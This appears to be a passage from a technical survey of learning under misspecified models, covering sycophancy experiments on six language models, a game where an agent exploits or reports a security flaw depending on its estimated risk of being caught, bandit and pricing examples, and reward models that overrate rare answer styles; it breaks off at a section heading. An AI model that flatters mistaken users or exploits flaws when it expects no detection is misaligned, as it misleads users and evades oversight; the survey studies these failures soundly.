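In the fourth row, each action makes the other look better. After a long run of agreeing, θ* is 0.2 and the best response is to correct. After a long run of correcting, θ* is 0.6 and the best response is to agree. Under Esponda and Pouzo's definition, agreeing 25% of the time is an equilibrium, because θ* is then one half and the learner is indifferent. This equilibrium is also attracting, since the learner agrees more when its share of agreeing answers is below 25% and less when it is above. The results of Esponda and colleagues imply that if a learner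 remembers all its data, this share would converge to 25%, although the learner would never stop switching. Its average approval would be 35%, compared with 40% for constant honesty. Xu and colleagues describe this row as a two-step cycle with no equilibrium, but they count only single actions as equilibria. Full alternation would require a learner that discards its old data and relearns from its latest policy alone.

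A learner that knew both approval rates would be honest whenever p_H exceeded p_S, which is true for half of all possible pairs of rates. With the one-parameter model, honesty is the only possible outcome when p_H is above one half and p_S is below it, which is true for a quarter of the pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that making honesty more rewarding than sycophancy is not enough to guarantee honesty. The algebra supports this for a learner with their model, so whether the conclusion applies to real systems depends largely on whether they have that model.

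### Six language models in two games

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They call these six model families, though they come from four developers. They prompted each language model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to check the history for what actually earned rewards. At each step the program showed a question from a mistaken user, such as one who thinks the earth is flat, and the language model chose AGREE or CORRECT. The program then gave a score of 1 with probability equal to the approval rate for that choice, and 0 otherwise.

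The experimenters tested each approval rate at ten levels, for 100 combinations. For each combination, they ran 50 steps with each of ten random seeds, for a total of 50,000 interactions per language model. The prompt contained only the ten most recent questions, choices and scores. They measured how often the language model agreed in the last ten steps and how often it switched from one choice to the other.

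The results broadly followed the four regions. When users mostly approved of honesty and disapproved of agreement, the median rate of agreement was near zero in all six. When the approval rates were reversed, it was close to 100%. When both rates were high, the results varied widely, and some runs stayed with agreement even though honesty was also well rewarded. Runs switched most often when both rates were low. The pattern was similar at a second sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's choices are.

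The second game concerned deception. Reporting a security flaw always earned 10 points, while exploiting it earned 100 if nobody noticed and −100 if the agent was caught. Exploiting earns more than reporting on average only if the chance of being caught is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 45%. In the theory, the agent's model restricts this chance to a fixed range, like the cap on the rater's error rate in the last section. If the true chance is 90% but the model allows at most 10%, the agent comes to expect 80 points from each exploit and loses 80 on average. If the range includes chances above and below 45%, an agent that is pessimistic enough about being caught will keep reporting indefinitely, because reporting gives it no evidence about that risk.

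Xu and colleagues created these restrictions with instructions. They told one version of each language model that it was optimistic, estimated the risk at below 10% and "rarely" updated this belief, even after failures. This version exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when it was certain to be caught. A pessimistic version, told that the risk was above 90%, almost never did so, even when there was no risk. These results show that the models followed instructions about how to treat evidence, but they only weakly support the claim that training produces such restrictions.

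A third version was instructed to estimate the risk from its results and keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. A learner with plenty of data is predicted to change its behaviour sharply at a risk of 45%, but the actual rate of exploitation declined gradually and often stayed above zero beyond that point. A short memory could explain much of this difference. At a true risk of 50%, ten exploits lead to four or fewer captures 38% of the time, which would make exploiting look worthwhile.

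### Other learners that would give a similar map

Xu and colleagues did not train any weights in these experiments. They treat the history in the prompt as the learner's belief, citing earlier work that interprets learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference. But the theorem on long-run behaviour concerns a learner whose evidence accumulates without limit, and the prompt never holds more than ten observations. The experiments therefore show how a language model reacts to a short list of scores, and it might react that way without any model of approval.

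One rule repeats a choice after a score of 1 and switches after a score of 0. For a learner that remembers one observation, this rule is the same as the one-parameter model, because a disapproved agreement counts as evidence for honesty. A second rule switches only after two scores of 0 in a row. The table gives the long-run share of agreeing answers under each rule, followed by the share of steps at which the rule switches.

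| Approval of agreeing / correcting | Reported for the language models | Switch after one zero | Switch after two zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% / 80% | agreement near zero | 20%, 32% | 9%, 6% |
| 80% / 20% | agreement near 100% | 80%, 32% | 91%, 6% |
| 60% / 80% | results vary widely | 33%, 27% | 23%, 5% |
| 20% / 40% | most switching | 43%, 69% | 39%, 28% |

The first rule chooses agreement too often in the top row to match the reported results, but the second comes close in every row. With approval rates of 60% and 80%, the second rule keeps choosing agreement for about nine steps at a time and honesty for about 30, so most runs would end with ten identical choices. In a 50-step experiment, that could easily look like two stable equilibria.

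A learner with a correct model could also produce the four regions. Suppose it keeps a separate estimate of each action's approval rate, starts both at 50%, always takes the action with the higher estimate and remembers only ten observations. If it has been agreeing and users approve 60% of the time, its estimate for agreeing will usually be above the 50% it assumes for honesty, so it has no reason to switch. When all ten observations concern the same action, it abandons that action if fewer than five were approvals, as does a learner with the one-parameter model and a uniform prior. With approval rates of 20% and 40%, it keeps going back to the neglected action, because its estimate for that action returns to 50% once the old failures drop out of its memory. Its starting estimates set the threshold at one half, its failure to explore causes the lock-in, and its forgetting causes the switching.

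Xu and colleagues did not run either kind of comparison. Their benchmark without misspecification is an agent that already knows both approval rates, so ruling it out leaves open an agent that is still learning them. The experiments are about equally consistent with the one-parameter model and with a correct model that has a short memory.

### Whether trained systems contain this model

Xu and colleagues assume that, during training, language models come to treat agreement and user satisfaction as the same thing. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, described in the first section, shows that training on approval can produce sycophancy, but the one-parameter model is a much more specific claim. It implies that every failure of an agreeing answer is evidence for honesty, and vice versa.

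The claim is exactly right for data in which raters compare an agreeing answer directly with an honest one, which is a common format. One of the two answers must win, so their probabilities of winning add up to one. The probabilities therefore cannot both be above one half or both be below it, which rules out the two regions where the wrong model causes trouble. The model is wrong for ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up, because users can like both kinds of answer or neither.

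When a training program does use single ratings, a standard policy-gradient update does not build in the trade-off. Such an update makes an answer more likely in proportion to its approval minus a baseline *b*. Suppose a chatbot agrees 90% of the time, and the approval rates are 60% for agreeing and 80% for honesty. An agreeing answer changes the log-odds of agreement by 0.1 × (approval − *b*) times the step size, and an honest one changes them by −0.9 × (approval − *b*) times the step size. On average the change is

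0.9 × 0.1 × (0.6 − b) − 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − b) = −0.018

times the step size. The baseline cancels out, and the chatbot moves towards honesty. With the same record, a one-parameter learner would have a best fit of 0.56 and continue to agree. Policy-gradient training can still get stuck if honest answers become too rare to sample, but the cause would be a lack of data.

Language models might still make this inference when they read feedback in a prompt, and an experiment could test this. The experimenter would give a language model a history containing only agreeing answers and ask it to predict how often users would approve of a correction. Under the one-parameter model, raising the approval of agreeing answers from 20% to 80% should lower this prediction from 80% to 20%. A language model with separate estimates for the two kinds of answer would not change its prediction.

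## Locking in by chance, cycling and misplaced credit

When a wrong model has two stable outcomes, as in the approval example with rates of 60% and 80%, early feedback can decide which one the learner reaches. The probability of each outcome depends on the learner's rule for choosing actions. One common rule is Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933. In each period the learner draws one model at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. A learner that gives a model a probability of 30% therefore acts on it 30% of the time. These draws make the learner try actions it is unsure about, and if one of its models is correct, its total regret typically grows only with the logarithm of time. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes the case where none of the models is correct.

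### Two actions and two wrong models

Suppose a learner has two actions, whose rewards vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. It considers only two models. Model one predicts an average of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so it recommends action 1. Model two predicts the reverse and recommends action 2. After a reward of *R* from action 1, Bayes' rule adds *R* − 0.5 to the log-odds of model one against model two. After the same reward from action 2, it subtracts *R* − 0.5. A reward above 0.5 therefore supports the model that recommends the action taken, and a lower reward counts against it.

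The average change in the log-odds after an action, called the drift, is the difference between the two models' KL divergences for that action's feedback. If the models predict *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the action and the real average is *g*, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives

drift = (m₁ − m₂)(2g − m₁ − m₂) / 2.

When the models recommend different actions, the signs of the two drifts determine the long-run result, unless a drift is exactly zero. The table shows the three possibilities.

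| Real averages, action 1 / action 2 | Drift after action 1 | Drift after action 2 | Long-run behaviour | Regret per period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 / 0.7 | +0.30 | −0.20 | keeps one action for ever | 0 or 0.1 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | +0.30 | +0.30 | keeps action 1 for ever | 0 |
| 0.3 / 0.2 | −0.20 | +0.30 | never settles | 0.04 |

With real averages of 0.8 and 0.7, both actions usually give a reward above one half, so taking either one tends to strengthen belief in the model that recommends it. Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming and prove that the learner becomes certain of one model or the other. Suppose the learner starts with even odds and its first reward from action 1 is −1. Its belief in model one drops from 50% to 18%, so it will probably take action 2 next, which will probably strengthen its belief in model two. In a numerical approximation, a learner that starts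 with even odds ends up with action 1 about 61% of the time. In the other 39%, it ends up taking action 2 forever and loses 0.1 per period on average. Luck can also correct a bad start, since a learner that starts with only 20% belief in model one still ends up with action 1 about 40% of the time.

The average drift is zero when the belief in model one is 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2) = 40%. The belief tends to rise when it is above this point and fall when it is below. An appendix by Dai and colleagues gives the same formula as the probability of locking in on action 1, but this contradicts their theorem, in which the probability depends on the starting belief. The theorem uses the fact that the chance of ending up with model one from any belief equals the average of that chance over the beliefs the learner could hold one period later. The figures of 61% and 40% above are approximate solutions to this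 equation.

With real averages of 0.8 and 0.2, model one fits better whichever action the learner takes, so the learner becomes certain of it from any starting belief short of certainty in model two. A correct model always wins this way if its rivals make different predictions about every action, because no model can fit better than the correct one. But a wrong model can also win, even if it ranks the worse action first. Suppose model one predicts 3 and 0, model two still predicts 0 and 1, and the real averages are 1.2 and 0.9. For action 1, model one is wrong by 1.8 and model two by 1.2. For action 2, they are wrong by 0.9 and 0.1. The drifts are −0.9 and −0.4, so the learner becomes certain of model two, takes action 2 forever and averages 0.3 less reward per period than action 1 would give. Model one ranks the actions correctly but exaggerates the difference between them, and fit depends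 on the size of the errors, not the ranking. Dai and colleagues list zero regret for this regime in their summary of the two-action case, which is true only if the winning model ranks the better action first. Their formula for larger sets of models also covers cases where it doesn't.

With real averages of 0.3 and 0.2, both actions usually give rewards below one half, so each tends to produce evidence against the model that recommends it. As the learner grows surer of model one, it takes action 1 more often, and the results weaken model one. In this self-defeating case, belief never settles, but its long-run distribution is the same from any uncertain start. The log-odds cannot drift away in either direction, so their drift must average zero over time. If action 1 makes up a share *a* of the learner's choices, then −0.2*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0, so *a* is 60%, and the regret is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04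 per period. Locking in gives about the same regret when averaged over many learners who start with even odds, but about two in five of those learners lose the full 0.1 per period in the long run and the rest lose nothing.

In a continuous approximation, the learner is more than 90% sure of one model or the other roughly 40% of the time. Dai and colleagues place this outcome outside the Berk–Nash framework because neither the belief nor the action settles. The 60% share is nevertheless part of a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because at that share the two models fit equally well, and an even belief makes the two actions look equally good. The equilibrium therefore predicts the average behaviour correctly but does not capture the swings in belief.

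The signs of the drifts depend on the models and the real rewards, so they are the same for other rules that choose actions from the posterior. A different rule changes how often the learner takes each action at a given belief, and therefore the chance of locking in on the wrong one. With more than two models, the learner typically rules out some of them, and the same analysis applies to the rest. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the drifts were independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that *m* models could balance would be 2 to the power 1 − *m*, or about 0.2% for ten models. This suggests that endless switching among many models is rare, but models written by the same designer probably share some errors, so their drifts would not be independent.

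### Prices that count against their own forecasts

Dai and colleagues apply these results to a firm that learns about demand while it sets its price. The firm is certain of a wrong figure for how steeply sales fall as its price rises, and it considers only two values for the overall level of demand. Suppose real sales average 15 − 2*p* at a price of *p*, but the firm believes they average either 12 − *p* or 8 − *p*. The price that maximizes expected revenue is 6 under the high forecast and 4 under the low one.

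At a price of 6, the forecasts are 6 and 2, and real sales average 3, which supports the low forecast and therefore a price of 4. At a price of 4, the forecasts are 8 and 4, and real sales average 7, which supports the high forecast and therefore a price of 6. Under Thompson sampling, the firm keeps switching forever and charges each price half the time. Its revenue averages 23 per period, whereas a constant price of 4 would bring in 28. Demand never changes in this example, though an outsider might look for changes in the market to explain the changes in price.

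A firm that overestimates how much buyers care about price cannot have this problem. If real sales average 7.5 − 0.5*p*, they are 4.5 at a price of 6 and 5.5 at a price of 4. Each result is closer to the forecast that led the firm to choose that price than to the other forecast, so the firm locks in on one of the two prices. Revenue is 27 at the higher price and 22 at the lower one, yet a firm that starts with even odds is equally likely to end up with either.

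Dai and colleagues credit Nyarko (1991) with the first example of such cycling, in which a monopolist with a wrong model of demand never stops changing its price. Cycling can happen without random draws. The monopolist in the last section switches between prices of 2 and 10 even though it always charges whichever looks better. The restriction to a few forecasts matters more. If the firm that considers only the forecasts 12 − *p* and 8 − *p* allowed any level of demand, but kept its wrong slope and always charged the best-looking price, it would settle on a price of 5. Real sales at that price average 5, so the best-fitting forecast is 10 − *p*, under which 5 is the best price. The firm would earn 25 per period, more than it earns by switching but less than it could earn at the best price.

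### Actions that reinforce beliefs

The switching firm's actions produce evidence against its beliefs. In a study of overconfidence by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), actions strengthen a wrong belief instead. The person in the last section who overrated her ability is a simple case. Cutting effort is the right response to a low return, but it makes her estimate of the return less accurate. When she works less, ability accounts for a larger share of her output, so her mistake about her ability has a larger effect on the estimate.

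Esponda and colleagues prove that a broad class of such learners eventually settle on one action with probability one. The learner must be estimating a single number within a fixed range, and each mixture of actions must have one best-fitting value. Higher actions must raise that value, and higher estimates must lead to higher actions. Every equilibrium with a single action must also survive small changes in the data. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack had proved convergence under narrower conditions, which included having only one equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, chance can again decide which one the learner reaches.

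Even if a learner never stops switching between actions, the share of its choices that go to each action may settle. In one of Esponda and colleagues' examples, an outcome is either 0 or 1. It is 1 with probability 75% after action 1 and 25% after action 2, but the learner believes that its action doesn't affect the outcome. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 if the outcome is 0, and action 2 earns a reward of 1 if the outcome is 1. The more often the learner takes action 1, the more often it sees an outcome of 1, and the better action 2 looks. The learner keeps switching forever, but each action's share approaches one half. It comes to expect a reward half the time but receives one a quarter of the time, because each action makes the outcome that would earn it a reward less likely.

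This learner's belief can settle at 50%, and does, because the learner allows every probability between 0 and 1. The Thompson sampler had only two models, with no middle value to settle on. Esponda and colleagues prove that the belief always converges if the learner estimates a single number, each mixture of actions has a unique best fit, and only finitely many values are possible in equilibrium.

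Their proof builds on the last section's result that belief stays close to the best fit for the action shares so far. After *t* periods, one more choice changes a share by at most about 1/*t*, so the shares move ever more slowly, and a generalised differential equation approximates their path. The best fit is a single number, which can only rise, fall or stay where it is, so it cannot go round in a circle.

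A learner that estimates more than one number can cycle. In another example there are three actions, each of which shifts the outcome in its own direction, and the learner again believes that its actions have no effect. After a long run of action 1 it prefers action 2, after a long run of action 2 it prefers action 3, and after a long run of action 3 it prefers action 1. In the only equilibrium, the learner takes each action one third of the time, but this equilibrium is repelling, so the share of time spent on each action keeps cycling around one third. The shares change more slowly as data accumulate, so each cycle takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor.

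### Credit for the wrong action

All the learners above knew which action had produced each result. Li and Pei (2020), in *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, study a learner that is wrong about this. Each outcome depends on an action taken some periods earlier, but the learner assumes a different delay. They mention football fans who credit the current manager with the effects of a predecessor's decisions. Apart from the delay, the learner's model is sound. Its hypotheses include the true relation between actions and outcomes, and every outcome is possible under all of them. Any two hypotheses give different outcome probabilities for every action. Rewards depend only on the outcome.

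If such a learner settles on an action, it settles on the best one. While it repeats an action, crediting an outcome to this period's action instead of last period's does no harm, because the two are the same. The learner then learns the true relation from the outcomes, and it would leave any action that was not the best. The learner makes mistakes only when it switches, because it credits the new action with the next outcomes, which still come from the old one.

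Li and Pei construct an example in which these mistakes never stop. Each outcome results from the previous period's action, but the learner attributes it to the current one. The outcome is either a win, worth 1, or one of two worthless results, called red and green here. The table gives the learner's three hypotheses when the small parameter in the example is 0.01.

| Hypothesis | Red / green / win after action A | Red / green / win after action B |
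| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 1% / 97% / 2% | 98% / 1% / 1% |
| Mostly red | 66% / 32% / 2% | 66% / 33% / 1% |
| Mostly green | 33% / 66% / 1% | 32% / 66% / 2% |

Action A is better, and B looks better only under the "mostly green" hypothesis. Suppose the learner gives each hypothesis a probability of one third, always takes the action that looks best for the current period, and happened to take B just before it started learning. It now takes A, but the next outcome comes from B and is almost certainly red. The true hypothesis gives red after A a probability of only 1%, so the learner's belief in that hypothesis falls from 33% to 1%. A's results then arrive and are mostly green. After two greens, "mostly green" is the most likely hypothesis and the learner switches to B. The next outcome, still from A, is also green. Green after B is very unlikely under the true hypothesis, so the learner's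 belief in it falls again.

A typical run then alternates between three periods of A and three of B. Each repetition of an action produces evidence for the truth, but each switch produces much stronger evidence against it. Over six periods, the odds of the truth against either alternative fall by a factor of about 100. The learner takes the worse action half the time and wins in 1.5% of periods, when it could win in 2%. If it had taken A before it started, the first outcome would probably have been green, raising its belief in the truth to 50%. It would then most likely have kept taking A and become nearly certain of the truth.

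The convergence result is compatible with endless switching because it applies only to learners that settle. Li and Pei prove that the worse action's long-run share in this example can be arbitrarily close to one half, given a small enough parameter and a suitable prior. By choosing hypotheses that keep the learner on the worse action for longer in each cycle, they can also bring the best action's share arbitrarily close to zero. Averaged over many runs, the best action's share cannot be exactly zero, because in some runs lucky outcomes make the learner nearly certain of the truth and it then keeps the best action. These proofs show that such losses are possible under hypotheses and priors chosen to produce them, but they don't estimate how common the losses are. If actions also had costs, an impatient learner that assumed the wrong delay could choose badly even after learning the true relation,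 because it would misjudge how soon the benefits would arrive.

Someone who knows the true delay can exploit the error by controlling when the switches happen. Li and Pei describe a policy-maker who wants a reform that the public can veto. The public judges each policy by the current period's results, which really come from the previous period's policy. In their symmetric example, one policy gives good results most of the time and the other gives bad results equally often. Suppose the existing policy is the better one. When the reform replaces it, the public credits the reform with the old policy's good results, and when the old policy returns, the public blames it for the reform's bad ones. On average, each switch counts in the reform's favour as strongly as each repetition counts against it. A repeating cycle of three periods of reform and one of the old policy contains two switches and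 two repetitions, so the evidence balances. Once the public favours the reform strongly enough, the policy-maker can therefore keep it in force close to 75% of the time with little risk of a veto. Li and Pei prove that 75% is the highest share the public's mistake can sustain in the long run.

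## Reward functions the learner cannot represent

A learner can receive the true reward plus noise and still misjudge its actions because no function it can fit matches that reward. Designers take this risk whenever there are too many actions to learn about one by one. A chatbot can't try every possible answer, so its reward model has to score new answers by the features they share with old ones, and the true reward may depend on those features in a way the model can't represent.

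The simplest such model is linear. It describes each action *a* by *d* numbers, called features, and predicts the reward

θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + … + θ_dφ_d(a),

where φ₁(*a*) is the action's first feature and the learner estimates the weights θ. It usually does so by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and observed rewards. The worst-case error ε is the largest gap between the true and predicted reward of any action, under the weights that make this largest gap as small as possible. If ε is zero, the model can be exactly right.

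### One feature and two actions

Suppose the only feature equals 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. Whatever θ is, the model predicts that action 2 is worth twice as much as action 1. If the true rewards are 1 and 3, no θ fits both. Data from action 1 alone give θ = 1, data from action 2 alone give θ = 1.5, and any mixture gives a value in between. All these values are positive, so every fit correctly ranks action 2 first. If the true rewards are 1 and 0.5, θ is again positive in every fit, so the model wrongly ranks action 2 first.

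| True rewards, action 1 / action 2 | Possible fits for θ | ε | Action the fit prefers | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / 3 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 / 10 | 1 to 5 | 2.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 / 1.1 | 0.55 to 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 / 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 / 3 | −1 to 1.5 | 1.67 | depends on the data | 2 |

The size of ε does not determine whether the learner chooses well. With rewards of 1 and 10, ε is more than five times as large as with 1 and 0.5, yet the learner picks the right action. It also does so with rewards of 1 and 1.1, where ε is three times the gap between the actions. In the bottom row, action 1 has the higher fitted reward if more than six sevenths of the data came from it, so the learner can get stuck on the wrong action, as in the last section.

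### When every fit picks the best action

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, look for the general condition that separates the harmless rows from the others. They call a set of true rewards robust if the least-squares fit ranks the best action first whatever mixture of actions the data came from. One can check this by solving for the weights that exactly fit each group of *d* actions with linearly independent features. If all these solutions rank the best action first, so does every least-squares fit, because each fit is a weighted average of the exact solutions, and averaging them keeps that action first.

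Suppose a chatbot can write short, medium or long answers, and it models reward as a linear function of length plus a constant. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 9, the lines through each pair of points all slope upwards, so every fit correctly prefers long answers, although ε is 1.75. If the rewards are 0, 3 and 2, ε is only 1, but no fit can rank medium answers first, because a sloping line is highest at one end.

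For robust rewards, simple algorithms work without modification. One is epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward but sometimes picks at random. If it picks at random with probability 1/√*t* in period *t*, its regret grows only with the square root of time. With rewards of 1 and 3 and no noise, it loses about 200 over 10,000 periods, all from random picks. With rewards of 1 and 0.5, which are not robust, it loses about 4,950 because it takes the better action only when it picks at random. Banerjee and Gopalan prove a similar square-root bound for LinUCB, which adds a larger bonus to more uncertain predictions. Both proofs require the rewards to stay robust under small changes, because averages of noisy rewards approach the true values only gradually.

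For decisions with several steps, fitted Q-learning starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it fits a function that predicts the immediate reward plus the best predicted total reward from later steps. The condition is now that if the next step's function ranks the best action first in every state, the current step's function does too. If this holds even after small changes in the frequencies of the data, the learner finds the best policy with high probability after enough episodes, however inaccurate its predicted values are.

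Banerjee and Gopalan illustrate this with a model whose predictions must be nearly equal for all actions. If the predictions can lie at most 0.1 from perfect equality, true rewards of 20 and 10 produce predictions of 15.07 and 14.93, which are badly wrong but in the right order. With two steps, however, shrinking the differences between rewards can make the learner choose the wrong opening move. Suppose the first move gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose actions give 10 and 0, while the second gives no reward and leads to a state whose actions give 20 and 10. The best total is 11 after the first move and 20 after the second. But the model predicts 10 for the best action after the first move and 10.07 for the best action after the second, so the learner chooses the first and loses 9. Banerjee and Gopalan conclude that their example is robust whenever the state after the opening move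 with the lower reward has the higher best reward. Their own inequality also requires the difference between those best rewards, after shrinking, to exceed the reward the learner gives up at the start.

### The cost in the worst case

Checking for robustness requires knowing the true rewards, which the learner is trying to find out. A designer may know only that ε is small. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) adapts an argument from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) to show how little that knowledge can help.

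Suppose one action in a million has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. In a space with enough dimensions, a million feature vectors of length 1 can all be nearly at right angles to one another. If a linear model's weights equal the rewarded action's features, the model predicts 1 for that action and between −ε and ε for every other, so the true reward is within ε of a linear function. But a reward of 0 only rules out the action tried, so the learner has to try about half a million actions on average to find the rewarded one. For ε = 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough to build this example.

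The learner needs far fewer trials if it accepts a larger loss. With *d* = 1,000 features, there are sets of actions for which finding one within 2ε of the best takes at least 18 trillion trials, even without noise. Finding one within 92ε never takes more than 8,000. The learner measures a well-chosen set of actions and fits the linear model to the results. Its prediction for an untried action is a weighted sum of the measurements, each of which may lie up to ε from the linear function. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most √(2*d*), so these deviations change the prediction by at most ε√(2*d*).

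With noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues study an algorithm that works in phases. In each phase it tries a well-chosen set of actions, fits the model, discards the actions that look clearly worse than the best, and then roughly doubles the number of trials for the next phase. After *n* periods with *k* actions, its regret is at most

C · [√(d n log(nk)) + ε n √d log n],

where C is a constant and the rewards of any two actions differ by at most 1. The square-root term is the cost of noise. It grows more slowly than time, so the loss per period from noise shrinks towards zero. The other term grows slightly faster than time because the algorithm may discard the best action and keep one that is worse by around ε√*d*. It then pays this difference in every later period, and more data don't help because the error is in the model. The factor log *n* arises because this can happen again in each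 phase, and the algorithm can avoid it if it knows ε.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two terms are equal after 1/ε² periods. With an error of 0.01, the noise term is therefore larger for about the first 10,000 periods, and the error term is larger after that. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on the bound for all rewards within ε of the model when there are about as many actions as periods. A learner can do better on robust rewards because the bound has to cover the worst case, including rewards like 1 and 0.5 in the table. The worst case is more severe in a Markov decision process. Lattimore and colleagues' guarantee there allows a loss of order ε√*d*/(1 − γ)², and at a discount factor of 0.9, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the error by 100.

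### Noise that is larger than the model assumes

A learner's model of reward includes the noise as well as the average. On fixed data, assuming too little noise gave the learner in an earlier example the right average with too narrow an interval around it. A learner that chooses its own actions can lose the best one this way. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove this for KL-UCB, an algorithm that gives each action an optimistic score and takes the highest. For normally distributed rewards the score is the action's average so far plus a bonus,

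√(2σ² log t / n),

where *t* is the current period, *n* is the number of times the learner has tried the action, and σ² is the variance that the designer assumed. If the assumption is correct, regret grows with the logarithm of time, and the algorithm achieves the lowest possible multiple of that logarithm. If the real variance σ₀² is larger, the expected number of wrong choices over *T* periods grows roughly as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²) or faster.

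The extra loss comes from runs in which the best action does badly in its first few trials. If its average after *n* trials is below the other action's true average by *z*, the algorithm does not try it again before period *T* as long as the bonus stays smaller than *z*, which means that *nz*²/(2σ²) exceeds log *T*. When *z* is large compared with the true gap between the actions, such a low average has probability of about exp(−*nz*²/(2σ₀²)), which equals T^(−σ²/σ₀²) when *nz*²/(2σ²) equals log *T*. The learner chooses wrongly in almost all *T* periods of such a run, so multiplying this probability by *T* gives the growth rate above.

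If the real variance is twice the assumed one, this rate is about √*T*, or 1,000 for a million periods. If the real variance is only 10% larger than assumed, the rate is about *T* to the power 0.09, or 3.5 for a million periods. Even a tiny error invalidates the logarithmic guarantee, as Fan and Glynn rightly say, but it may matter little in a run of ordinary length.

The same failure occurs when the learner assumes the right variance but successive rewards from an action resemble each other, as they might if one user in a bad mood rated several answers in a row. In Fan and Glynn's example, each reward has a correlation *c* with the one before, and T^(−(1 − c)/(1 + c)) replaces the probability above. At *c* = 0.5, the expected number of wrong choices grows at least roughly as fast as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million periods. Fan and Glynn propose exploring more than the model requires.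 In the normal case, the learner can do this by assuming a larger variance, and the algorithm is safe as long as the assumed variance is at least the real one. Ordinary regret increases in proportion.

### Low error on the data and high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on test data similar to its training data. Lattimore and colleagues point out that a linear model does well by this standard. Its average squared error tends towards order ε², without the factor *d*, because large errors on rare actions hardly affect the average. But a policy that maximises predicted reward favours the actions that the model overrates, even if they are rare in the data.

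*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a low test error can limit regret after this shift in distribution. It measures test error as the average gap between the true and learned reward on the data distribution, divided by the true reward's range. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with a test error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a limit *L*.

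If the data include every action in every state with some positive probability, a small enough test error does guarantee low regret. Lukas Fluri (2025) gives the condition in a summary of the work. When the learner faces the same decision every time, it reduces to

ε < D_min · L / √2,

where D_min is the probability of the rarest action in the data. Suppose the rarest style of answer makes up one in 100,000 examples and the limit on regret is 0.1. The test error must then be below 0.0000007. The exact requirement is at most a factor of √2 looser, so a better proof would not help much.

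For any fixed test error, many data distributions are unsafe. Fluri gives the example of a reward model that correctly penalises harmful answers to dangerous requests in ordinary text, but scores them highly in a style that is very rare in its training data, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. A chatbot trained on these scores may learn to answer in that style. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the rare style is worthless, but the reward model scores it at 1.01 and every other answer correctly. If the style is rare enough, the test error is only about 0.00001, yet the policy that maximises the learned reward uses the style every time and has a regret of 1. If ε is the permitted test error and there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no state-action pairs, every data distribution is unsafe. With a permitted error of 1% and 100 bad styles, at least one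 style must make up 1% of the data or less, and the reward model can be badly wrong about it.

A KL penalty for moving away from the original policy reduces this danger without removing it. Let the weight of the penalty be 0.1, and suppose the original policy uses the rare style once in 100,000 answers while all its other answers have a reward of 1. With a learned score of 1.01, the rare style remains about as rare as before. With a score of 3, the odds of using it become

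0.00001 × exp((3 − 1)/0.1) ≈ 4,850 to 1,

although the test error is still only 0.00003. The penalty protects against small errors on rare answers but not against large ones.

These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model would pass the test, even if training would almost never produce that model. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case and leaves open how much of the trouble seen in practice has this cause. The mismatch can also occur when the reward model can represent the true reward, if there is too little data on rare answers. But a model that cannot represent the true reward usually has an error that no amount of data will remove, and that error may be larger than the guarantee allows.

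### Rewards for states that never occur

Some learners apply their reward model to situations that cannot happen. A model-based learner plans by simulation, using a dynamics model to predict the next state and a reward model to score it. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives the example of a simple video game in which a ship fires at targets. The reward is −1 for each shot, 20 for a hit in the middle of a target, and 10 for any other hit. The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch around it. The patch is too small to show a bullet approaching from below, so when the bullet hits, the model produces a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game.

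This image never occurs in real play, so no record of play contains the right reward for it, and a reward function that is correct for every real state could assign it any value. The useful value is 20, which the player would receive at that moment in the real game. If the reward function assigns 0 instead, the planner counts only the penalty of 1 for shooting and has no reason to fire, although the shot would earn a net 19 in the real game.

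Talvitie therefore runs the dynamics model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and trains the reward model to predict the real reward from the simulated image. He proves that the error in the planner's estimate of total reward is at most the discounted sum of the differences between the real rewards and the predictions from simulated states. The usual bound is never tighter, because it assumes that the reward for every wrong state is also wrong by the maximum amount. The proof applies to deterministic environments and to simulations in which the actions don't depend on the state, such as random actions. In his experiments, this training greatly improved play with a flawed dynamics model, while a perfect reward function could lead to disastrous plans. The learned rewards fit the errors of one dynamics model, so a new dynamics model would need a new reward model.

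### Direct preference optimisation with a limited policy

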